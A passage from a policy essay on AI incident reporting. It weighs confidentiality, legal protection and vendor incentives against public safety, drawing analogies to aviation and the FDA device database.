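The legal protection is also missing. A hospital that describes an error to a model's developer would normally have only its contract to keep the description private, and a court might order either party to produce it. No regulator has promised to treat a vendor more leniently for reporting a fault early. AI has no established body like NASA whose staff can question the reporter and are trusted by both the developer and the deployer. Wei and Heim find that existing public databases of AI incidents often lack the information needed to learn from the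 incidents and receive too little support from companies. Most of the largest contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

An industry could build some of this without new laws. A group of hospitals could choose one body to receive their reports, agree on a short form, and require their vendors to report faults to developers. Protection from lawsuits would be the hardest part to replace.

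### Confidentiality and embarrassment

A company can use confidentiality to protect its own reputation. A vendor whose tool omits allergies might say patient privacy prevents it from discussing the problem. A developer might cite its customer contracts when the real difficulty is that its model performed badly. According to Stein and colleagues, commercial interests can conflict with public safety where governments have offered full confidentiality for monitoring after release. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages developers from releasing usage data even when publication would benefit the public.

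The Frontier Model Forum defends confidentiality by arguing that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or harm to their competitive position. That fairly describes how companies behave, and the aviation system depends on similar protections. But those protect the pilot who admits a mistake, while the type of aircraft stays in the public record. The FDA's database of device reports likewise names the product but generally not the hospital.

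AI companies could follow that rule by publishing the model, its version and the fault, but not the deployer's name. For example, the invented report "Claude Opus 4.8 dropped allergies from summaries of long consultations" identifies only Anthropic, so a developer could hardly justify withholding it to protect a hospital.

The rule is harder to apply to vendors. If a vendor has only three customers, naming its product could identify all of them. An outside reviewer with access to the full account could decide whether that risk is real and which details must be removed. If the vendor decides alone, readers can't tell whether it left out the product's name to protect the hospitals or itself.
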